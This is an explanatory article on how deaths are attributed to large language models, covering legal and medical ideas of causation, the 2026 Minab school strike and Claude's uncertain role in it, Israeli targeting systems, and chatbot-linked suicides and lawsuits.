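# Deaths attributed to large language models: the evidence from war, insurance, health care and suicide

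## What would count as a death caused by a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since 2023, relatives, lawyers, journalists and officials have blamed LLMs for deaths in air strikes, deaths after insurers refused to pay for care, deaths after bad medical advice, and suicides and murders that followed long conversations with a chatbot.

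Some writers add these deaths together and speak of a "body count". The phrase appears in the headline of The Present Age's *ChatGPT Will Watch You Die*, a newsletter article about one suicide and one murder-suicide. MEXC's *LLM deaths reach 23 after man dies* (2026), an item on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page, put the total at 23 in March 2026, citing the website LLMDeathCount. That website tracks deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, so its total would exclude deaths from air strikes or refused insurance claims.

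Other collections use different criteria. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. One entry, *AI-Driven Insurance Claim Denials Lead to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026), lists deaths among the results of "AI systems" that process insurance claims. That term covers far more than language models. Anyone counting deaths must first decide which software to include and how close the link between the software and a death must be.

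### The software and the people around it

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. The developer adjusts these first to make the model predict existing text well, then to make its answers useful. Many products also add search results or documents to the text the model processes.

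This loop has no step that checks the finished sentence against the facts unless someone adds one. A summary can read well and still leave out the most important line. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for civil wrongs, points out that this makes blame difficult to assign, because a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make in reply to a new input.

A predictive algorithm only estimates a number or a category from records, and is not a language model. For example, naviHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. An image-recognition model takes a picture and returns labels, such as "truck", often with a position and a confidence score.

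A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes options to a person, who makes the decision. In a military system, an image-recognition model might mark vehicles on satellite pictures, a predictive algorithm might rank them, and an LLM might write up the result for an officer. A decision-support system may contain all of these parts or none of them. The US military's targeting and intelligence platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, includes LLMs along with many other components, so its use in a strike does not by itself show that an LLM shaped the strike. How a system is divided into parts also affects what people see as the cause. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered an AI system split into an LLM and an agentic tool, the part that takes actions, and judged the tool to be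 more causal.

The developer is the company that makes the model, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the operator is the person who acts on its output. In a hospital, these might be a software company, the hospital and a doctor. When someone uses a chatbot at home, the developer is usually also the deployer, and the user is the operator.

### What "caused" can mean

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In *Doull v. Foster*, Justice Kafker (2021) wrote for the highest court of Massachusetts that there is no limit on the number of but-for causes a harm can have. So if a doctor's carelessness was a but-for cause of a death, a model's error could also be one.

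The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose two people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing one fire would not have saved the house, so by this test neither fire caused the loss, which is absurd. American law makes an exception for such cases. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) quotes the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law: each act counts as a cause if it would have caused the harm on its own.

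The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a more general solution from philosophers, which counts something as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) of conditions. The first fire, dry timber and the absence of rain are together enough to burn the house. Dry timber and the absence of rain are not enough without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason.

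Timing matters too. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause, even though the second would have burned the house within the hour. Everyone dies eventually, so the useful question about a death is whether the person would have died *when they did* without the suspected cause.

A contributing cause is one of several factors that together brought about a harm or made it more likely. Every but-for cause is a contributing cause, but the reverse does not hold, because a factor can raise the odds of a harm that would have come anyway. Doctors often work at this level. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the psychosis, but counted it among several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration. (The report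 concerns an illness, not a death.)

Attributable deaths are the difference between the number of deaths in a population and the number expected without the exposure. If researchers expect 100 deaths in a group over a year, and 110 occur once the group starts using a product, with nothing else changed, then 10 deaths are attributable to the product, but nobody can identify which 10. If the product only added deaths and prevented none, the chance that it accounts for any given one of the 110 is 10/110, or about 9%.

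Lawyers call this gap the difference between general causation (whether an exposure can cause a disease) and specific causation (whether it did so in a particular person). Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* covers the distinction. Some compensation schemes use a threshold to decide individual claims. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), radiation claims succeed if the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the harm. In the example, meeting that threshold would take 200 deaths where researchers expected 100. If there were 110, the product would have caused ten deaths, but no family could meet the threshold on these figures alone.

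Attributable deaths are also a net figure. If conversations with a chatbot contribute to 40 suicides and avert 30, the difference is again ten.

### Four tests, and the evidence that can meet them

For a single death, the question comes down to four tests:

1. Is the death established?
2. Was an LLM involved?
3. Did its output change what someone did?
4. Would the death otherwise not have happened?

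The fourth criterion is the but-for test, with the exception for two sufficient causes. If a death meets the first three criteria but the fourth is uncertain, the model may still be a contributing cause.

Chat logs are mostly relevant to the second and third tests. They record what the model wrote, when, and how the person replied, but not the rest of the person's life, and one side in a dispute may have chosen which pages to release. Lying in sworn filings, such as affidavits and testimony, carries a penalty, but a witness can swear to a guess in good faith. Evidence for the first test usually comes from official inquiries by coroners, regulators or military investigators, who can often demand records that families and reporters cannot get.

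Medical case reports add a clinician's examination, which news stories lack. Case reports on chatbots and psychosis can show only an association in time, according to the review *The Parallel Consultation*. Another review, *Characterizing the spiral*, found no reported case that had established a causal relationship between AI use and a delusion. Doctors face the same difficulty with suspected drug reactions. They can use the Naranjo algorithm, a scored questionnaire that includes whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again and whether something else could explain it. After a death, doctors cannot observe the effect of a second exposure. Even with such tools, assessments vary from one evaluator to the next, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*.

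Only population studies can provide an estimate of attributable deaths, and there is little evidence so far. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that the design of chatbots causes emotional or relational harm at the population level, but a growing body of work that reports correlation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 3,137 articles, of which 119 met its criteria. Those 119 include conceptual papers and vignette studies, in which researchers give written cases to a chatbot, so not all of them provide evidence about real users.

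The computer scientist Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that many governments require reports of harm from medicines and medical devices but not from chatbots, so incident databases cover chatbot harm very unevenly. He would rather have data from health providers, and gives the example of a Danish study in which Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric notes for chatbot use that had done harm. Such a search doesn't rely on news reports, but it can find only what clinicians recorded.

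This evidence comes in three grades. An allegation is a claim by a party to a dispute. A reported finding is a conclusion that a named investigator, journalist or researcher reached after examining evidence. An established fact has independent confirmation, from records or an official finding, that no party seriously contests.

### What a complaint establishes

Much of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints, the documents that usually open civil lawsuits. *Complaint*, a glossary entry from the St. Lucie court clerk in Florida, defines a complaint as a statement of the alleged facts and the action the plaintiff wants from the court. In American federal courts, a lawyer normally signs the complaint, but not under oath. It establishes that someone has made a claim, against whom, and on what legal theory. Including a chat log in a complaint doesn't make the log stronger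 or weaker evidence.

A judge's early ruling that a lawsuit can proceed does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go forward. The facts in the complaint were "taken as true" for that order, and the judge considered whether they would make liability plausible. The same order applied a stricter rule when deciding whether the court had power over a defendant from another state. If the defendant disputes that power with affidavits, the plaintiff must answer with affidavits or other competent proof.

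The parties in the Garcia case settled without a trial, and the suit ended in October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records on an app company's website. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. A settlement does not show whether the company caused the death.

Databases can record allegations as findings. OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026) mentions lawsuits "alleging wrongful death" but classes the event as one in which AI use "directly" caused significant harm. A total built from such entries would include deaths that a language model is only alleged to have caused.

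### An invented case

A patient's chart records a severe penicillin allergy. The hospital uses an LLM to summarise charts, and the summary omits the allergy. A doctor reads the summary and prescribes a penicillin, and the patient dies within the hour.

The post-mortem shows a fatal allergic reaction, which settles the first test. The hospital's system log shows that an LLM wrote the summary, and that the doctor opened it but not the full chart. The doctor testifies that she would have chosen another drug had she known about the allergy. All four tests are met, and the model's omission of the allergy is a but-for cause of the death. The doctor's decision not to open the chart is also a but-for cause. If the pharmacy's allergy alert was out of order that day and would otherwise have stopped the prescription, its failure is a third.

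Now change one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Result |
|---|---|
| A simple template that copies fields from the chart produced the summary | The second test fails. Software contributed to the death, but no LLM did. |
| The doctor prescribed without opening the summary | The third test fails. |
| The doctor also saw the allergy in the full chart, but trusted the summary | All four still hold. The doctor showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. |
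| The chart never recorded the allergy | The fourth test fails. A faultless summary would have led to the same prescription. |
| The post-mortem shows that an unrelated blood clot killed the patient | The fourth test fails. The omission was a real error and changed the prescription, but the patient would have died anyway. |
| The hospital kept no copy of the summary, and the doctor cannot recall it | The third test is unproven, which is different from failed. |

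In *Doull v. Foster*, a jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, but that this had not caused the patient's death. An expert had testified that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Justice Kafker.

Other changes to the case make the answer less clear. Suppose the patient already had severe pneumonia, and her doctors put her chance of surviving it at 40%. The allergic reaction weakens her and she dies two days later. Nobody can know whether she would otherwise have lived, so the fourth test is unresolved, but the omission is a contributing cause because it took away whatever chance she had.

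Or suppose that a second doctor, who never saw the summary, orders another penicillin at the same moment, and that either dose would have killed her. As with the two fires, both prescriptions count as causes. A list of LLM deaths and a list of ordinary prescribing errors could each correctly include her, but adding the lists together would count her twice.

The hardest part is deciding what to imagine in the model's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standing weakness of but-for reasoning, because we know what to remove from the story but not what to put there instead. If we are asking whether this error killed this patient, the natural comparison is a correct summary, and the answer is yes. To find out whether the hospital's use of the model increases deaths, we would instead compare its summaries with those that tired staff would have written without it.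 If the staff would have missed more allergies than the model does, using the model would reduce deaths overall, even though its mistake killed this patient.

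## What part did a language model play in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics soon blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) traced the suspicion to reports that the US had used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, and to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

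The public evidence points to an old mistake in a target database, which people had several chances to correct. Whether Claude made any difference is unknown.

### The strike and the number of dead

The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 am, during the school week. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts created in 2022, published its investigation in September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, one of Iran's armed forces. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. One struck the lower floor, and the other struck the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them.

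Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The US is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and its operations in the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

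Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Shalev gives the investigators' figure as 157, of whom 123 were children. Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, though the victims he listed (120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. Iranian state media reported 168. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, an analysis from the weeks after the strike, puts it at 175.

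Some larger figures also cover a second strike that day, on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd. AP gives at least 178 dead for the two strikes together, and Gritten (2026), in *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, gives at least 177. AP puts the Lamerd dead at 22, which would leave 155 or 156 for Minab. The lowest and highest counts differ by about twenty, but this doesn't affect the first of the four tests, because the deaths are an established fact.

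### What the UN mission concluded

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missile was meant to hit the school building, so it did not land there by accident after missing the naval base next door. That does not establish that the people who aimed it knew what was inside the building. Some accounts nevertheless make the finding sound like a deliberate attack on children. YAC News, for example, opened its story by saying that the missile "was aimed at a primary school".

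The UN mission called the US strike reckless because the US had struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Reuters quoted this passage, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission held that the failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence.

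Reuters first reported that the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The corrected story, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers instead to the school's proximity to the Guard's naval complex. The correction matters for the question of AI because AI tools help most with new targets chosen in a hurry, and a tip about a commander would have meant a target of that kind. A building beside a naval complex is more likely to have been on a target list for years.

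"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev, so it presumably had no American targeting records. Without them, it could hardly have identified the planners' software.

### From target list to strike order

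Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* has described how the US military chooses what to strike. Defense One sets out his account in six steps:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. It also draws up "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
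3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with the available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners convert the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write orders for military units.

Much of this can happen years before a war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Guard's complex in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", one that analysts select in advance. It was probably on a list that the US has compiled over decades and Central Command maintains. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and the building should have been removed from it if anyone had identified it as a school.

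In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can ask to have computer vision software look for changes between satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this before the Minab strike.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main software for this work. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google developed in the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 because its employees objected to helping the Pentagon, and Palantir took over. Maven now combines tools for command and control, target intelligence and damage assessment with AI models for narrow tasks, such as detecting objects in satellite images.

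According to Defense One, Maven's three main functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. It generates targets by cross-referencing public information with closed sources, which probably include the military's classified databases. Maven is therefore used mainly in steps 2 and 3 of Joshi's list, and again after the strike. Albergotti describes staff who plan strikes by clicking and dragging within one program, which can also suggest targets and help them rank the ways to hit each one.

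None of this requires a language model. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, notes that Central Command's chief technology officer credited Project Maven's computer vision with helping identify the targets of earlier American strikes in Iraq.

Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target. Cooper has said AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One argues that this speed was the problem at Minab, because Maven moved targets through the process faster than people could verify them. Speed can only be part of the explanation, because the mistake was already about ten years old.

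### How the school stayed on the list

The school building used to be part of the naval base. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One's summary of a *New York Times* report on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the information on the site, apparently missed the change and still listed the building as part of the base.

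In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that this tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If that is right, people reviewed the entry again after 2019 and approved it.

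The school was not hard to find. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

Senior officers may also have known that the list was unreliable. According to three CNN sources cited by Common Dreams, commanders received warnings about their badly outdated database of Iranian targets but bypassed the warnings for "expediency". This seems to conflict with Albergotti's account, in which reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were about the database in general and never reached the people who checked the Minab entry.

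Wes Bryant, a former adviser on precision warfare at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, says in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that the targeting data may have been more than a decade old. He also says the military never checked whether the building was still a military target or whether there were civilians inside.

Claude cannot have caused the original mistake, because Anthropic released the first version of Claude in 2023, at least seven years after the fence went up and four years after the analyst's note. At most, Claude could have repeated the error, failed to catch it, or helped speed up the work so much that people had less time to catch it.

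### Did Claude suggest targets?

Accounts of Claude's job in the Iran campaign differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One, relying on Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that does not directly recommend targets. It says Claude helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and AI models, and serves as an interface that simplifies the operator's work. Albergotti also gives Claude a modest role, writing that it scans and summarises documents and that Maven uses the results.

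Defense One also argues that Maven can work without Claude. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any LLM, and Palantir was already offering its users other AI models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. But this does not establish what Claude did on 28 February, when it was part of Maven.

The evidence for the larger role is also indirect. The *Washington Post* reported that "AI tools" were helping to "pick targets", which could refer to any of the models in Maven. A logistics programmer at the defense department told the website *Week in Worcester* that the department had integrated a "Claude-based system" into many core operational decisions over the past year. The programmer was giving a first-hand account of the department, but may never have seen how Central Command chooses targets.

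The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an officer types a request for naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz. Claude turns the request into a database search, another part of Maven finds and scores the sites, and Claude writes up the result as a ranked list. A reporter could fairly write that Claude suggested the targets, though an engineer could fairly object that it only passed on another module's results. Either way, Claude's write-up could matter, because it could leave out a warning that was in the underlying record.

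Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company does not know how the military used its model. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* treats it as unclear whether any AI played a part at Minab.

### Would software have done better?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists before a war. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people, and a closer look at the images or a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

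This argument is convincing about the internet search but less so about the images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The figures are old, and spotting a new wall by comparing two photographs is a different task from naming an object in one. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the software would have caught what the analysts missed. One analyst did catch it, in 2019, but the military's systems did not pass the correction on to the people who needed it.

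Human error doesn't rule out a contribution from software. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti of a future risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". If reviewers at Central Command were already doing this in February, the failure would have been both human and technical.

### The Pentagon's unpublished report

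Reuters reported on 5 March that the Pentagon's own investigators, who are best placed to know, had found in an initial inquiry that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Six days later the *Washington Post* confirmed through a US official and a person familiar with the targeting that the strike appeared to be American, and attributed it to a probable intelligence error on the target list (also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

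The Pentagon then began a fuller, independent investigation, and its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. In June President Trump cited an investigation when he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to disclose the findings within a week, but it did not do so.

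Some of the contents leaked in September. Bloomberg reported that the review pointed to staff cuts, including among those who work to prevent civilian harm, to excessive trust in Maven, and to the pace of a campaign with more than 1,000 targets in a day. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the inquiry, who said that the US knew within hours that its own military was responsible. (Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and Iran has an obvious interest in the story.)

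Of these leaks, the finding about trust in Maven is the most relevant to the role of software. If planners assumed that somebody had checked a site because it was in the system, that would be automation bias. But trusting Maven too much would not necessarily mean trusting Claude too much, because planners could have relied on an old database entry shown in Maven that no language model had processed.

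In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). A month after the elections, the Pentagon still does not seem to have published it.

### Maven, Claude and the four tests

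The remaining three tests give different results for Maven and for Claude.

| Test | Maven Smart System | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Was it involved? | Probably. It was Central Command's main targeting software, and the leaked findings mention it. | Unproven. Press reports place it inside Maven during the campaign, but no public evidence connects it with this target. |
| Did its output change what someone did? | Possibly. This depends on the leaked finding that staff trusted Maven too much. | Unproven. |
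| Would the deaths otherwise not have happened? | Uncertain. | Unproven, and doubtful if all it did was repeat the database. |

Even a clear yes in every row of Maven's column would show only that a decision-support system had contributed to the deaths.

Claude's part in the strike depends largely on what text it received. If an officer asked it to summarise the target's file, and the file described a naval facility, an accurate summary would have described a naval facility too. If Claude had access to the 2019 note, or to public information about the school, and left it out, then mentioning it might have led someone to take the building off the target list. Nobody has reported that Claude left out such information.

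If Claude or another part of Maven ranked the targets in Minab, the ranking might also have moved the strike forward to the first day. Any effect was probably small, because a Revolutionary Guard naval base is an obvious early target in a war with Iran. The detonation points on the base itself suggest that the planners wanted to hit the whole complex, and staff without any AI might well have put it in the first wave.

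The effect of speed is the hardest to judge. Without Maven, planners could not have prepared so many strikes so quickly, and reviewers might have had longer to look at each one. But the military had already missed the school during years of peace, when it was under less time pressure. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at recent images or search for the site online.

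The timing of the strike also matters, because the missiles hit on a school morning and the building would probably have been empty at night. Any person or program that set the time could therefore be a but-for cause of the children's deaths, even if the building would have been a target anyway. The Pentagon's records should show who set the time and whether they relied on anything Claude wrote.

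## What is known of language models in other military operations?

Language models were also reportedly used in Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon, and in the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has publicly traced a death in any of these operations to something an LLM wrote. The two Israeli programs that critics most often blame for deaths, Lavender and the Gospel, are not language models.

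### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. An intelligence officer who used it told the Associated Press that the scores run from 0 to 100. Officers choose a cut-off, and anyone who scores above it can become a target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) worked out the probable method from a presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The method, called positive unlabelled learning, starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to a militant group. An algorithm finds traits that these people share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. These traits may include being in a chat group with a suspect, or changing phones or addresses often. Many civilians also have these traits, especially those the war has displaced.

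The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

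Most public information about Lavender's accuracy comes from six intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relays their accounts. At one stage Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men. Unit 8200 checked a random sample and concluded Lavender was right 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it.

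But "right" depended on whom the military counted as a militant. One officer said that when the military used a broader definition, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

We also cannot calculate from the error rate how many people died by mistake, because the officers' accounts do not include how many of the listed men the IDF attacked. Two officers said that early in the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant, so even a correct identification could lead to many civilian deaths.

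Accounts of human review differ. One officer told Abraham he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The Washington Post's sources said vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. They also said the IDF at first required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and later only one. Some soldiers, they said, attacked without any. These accounts may all be accurate for different units or weeks.

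The IDF calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denies using AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. That is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or a program based on the same technology.

Whichever side is right, deaths linked to Lavender and the Gospel are not evidence of how reliable language models are. Lavender produces a score and the Gospel produces a location, and neither task requires writing sentences. Unit 8200 developed Lavender in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

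A language model could still contribute indirectly. Lavender's scores draw partly on intercepted phone calls, so a mistranslated call could raise someone's score.

### Commercial models in Gaza and Lebanon

The best evidence of such a link is *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based on internal company data and interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army. The reporters found that by March 2024 the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The army bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

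An Israeli intelligence officer said the army uses Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages. He searches the results, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Analysts can then compare what they find with the army's own targeting systems.

The company data do not show which OpenAI models were used, so some of this work may not have involved an LLM. OpenAI's Whisper, for instance, transcribes speech and is not an LLM. It sometimes adds words that nobody said, but the reporters did not establish that the army used it.

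One officer described two specific errors to the Associated Press:

- In Arabic, the word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher is also the word for "payment". A machine translated it wrongly, and the person who checked the translation did not notice at first. The mistake could have put people who were only talking about payments on target lists. The officer happened to be there and caught it.
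- A spreadsheet called "finals" was attached to several people's profiles as evidence against them. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students. The officer caught this too.

The first is a translation error, though the officer did not identify the software. The second seems to have come from misidentifying a document, which either an LLM or a simple keyword search could have done.

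The same officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. This is the most direct public testimony that language software has affected Israeli targeting, but it comes from one anonymous witness, who did not say whether anyone died as a result.

The investigation also covers an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023. It hit Hoda Hijazi's car as she was driving away from the fighting and killed her mother and her three daughters, aged 10 to 14. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake.

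An Israeli officer thought that AI had probably pinpointed a house, that other intelligence could have placed a suspect there, and that a car had then left it. He said that people would have made the decision to strike and that the error could have happened at any stage. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. The deaths are established, but nobody has shown that a language model was involved.

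The OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), an AI-written entry in its incident database, attributes civilian deaths "directly" to errors in translation and targeting. It lists high school students among those wrongly targeted, but the officer said he had caught that mistake, so a death count based on this entry would include a near miss.

The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. The "payment" case shows that such a check can fail, at least at first. In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged selling AI services to the Israeli military during the war but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

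### Unit 8200's own Arabic model

Three Israeli security sources confirmed that Unit 8200 has also built its own language model, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian. OpenAI had refused to let the unit run its model on an internal, offline system, and existing models could not handle spoken Arabic dialects. One source said the unit trained its own model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations.

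The model was meant to let officers ask questions about a particular person. A search engine would return the calls in which two names appear, whereas the model might answer that the two people had met. That is quicker, but an officer who does not open the calls cannot tell whether the answer is true. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project during their reserve duty, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense.

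The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and when the investigation appeared in March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started to use it.

Smaller language models were already in use in the occupied West Bank. The sources said that these models translate conversations into Hebrew, flag people whose words suggest "troublemaking", and have helped predict who might throw stones at soldiers. The sources describe the harm as more frequent arrests and do not link any of the models to a death.

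### Claude in the Venezuela raid

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the US military had used Claude in its raid on Caracas on 3 January, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people (Christou, 2026, *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says*).

Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and may have done so here, but that is a guess.

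Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a short summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report, mentions "AI-enabled targeting" that helped bomb several sites in Caracas. Christou, writing about the same report, found it unclear how the military had used Claude. Even if AI did help choose the sites, it might have been a program other than Claude.

*AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) states that a court ruling in September reportedly confirmed Claude's involvement in the operation, but Claude's function remained undisclosed. The second of the four tests is therefore close to settled for the operation as a whole. The third remains open because nobody outside the government knows what Claude wrote or who acted on it.

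President Trump also consulted Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, before the operation, according to Lrytas' *D. Trumpui operaciją Venesueloje padėjo suorganizuoti dirbtinis intelektas* (2026), a Lithuanian news report that relays The Independent's account of a *Time* article. Even if true, this does not show that Grok's answers changed his decision.

### What Anthropic would not let Claude do

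The raid worsened a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the Minab strike.

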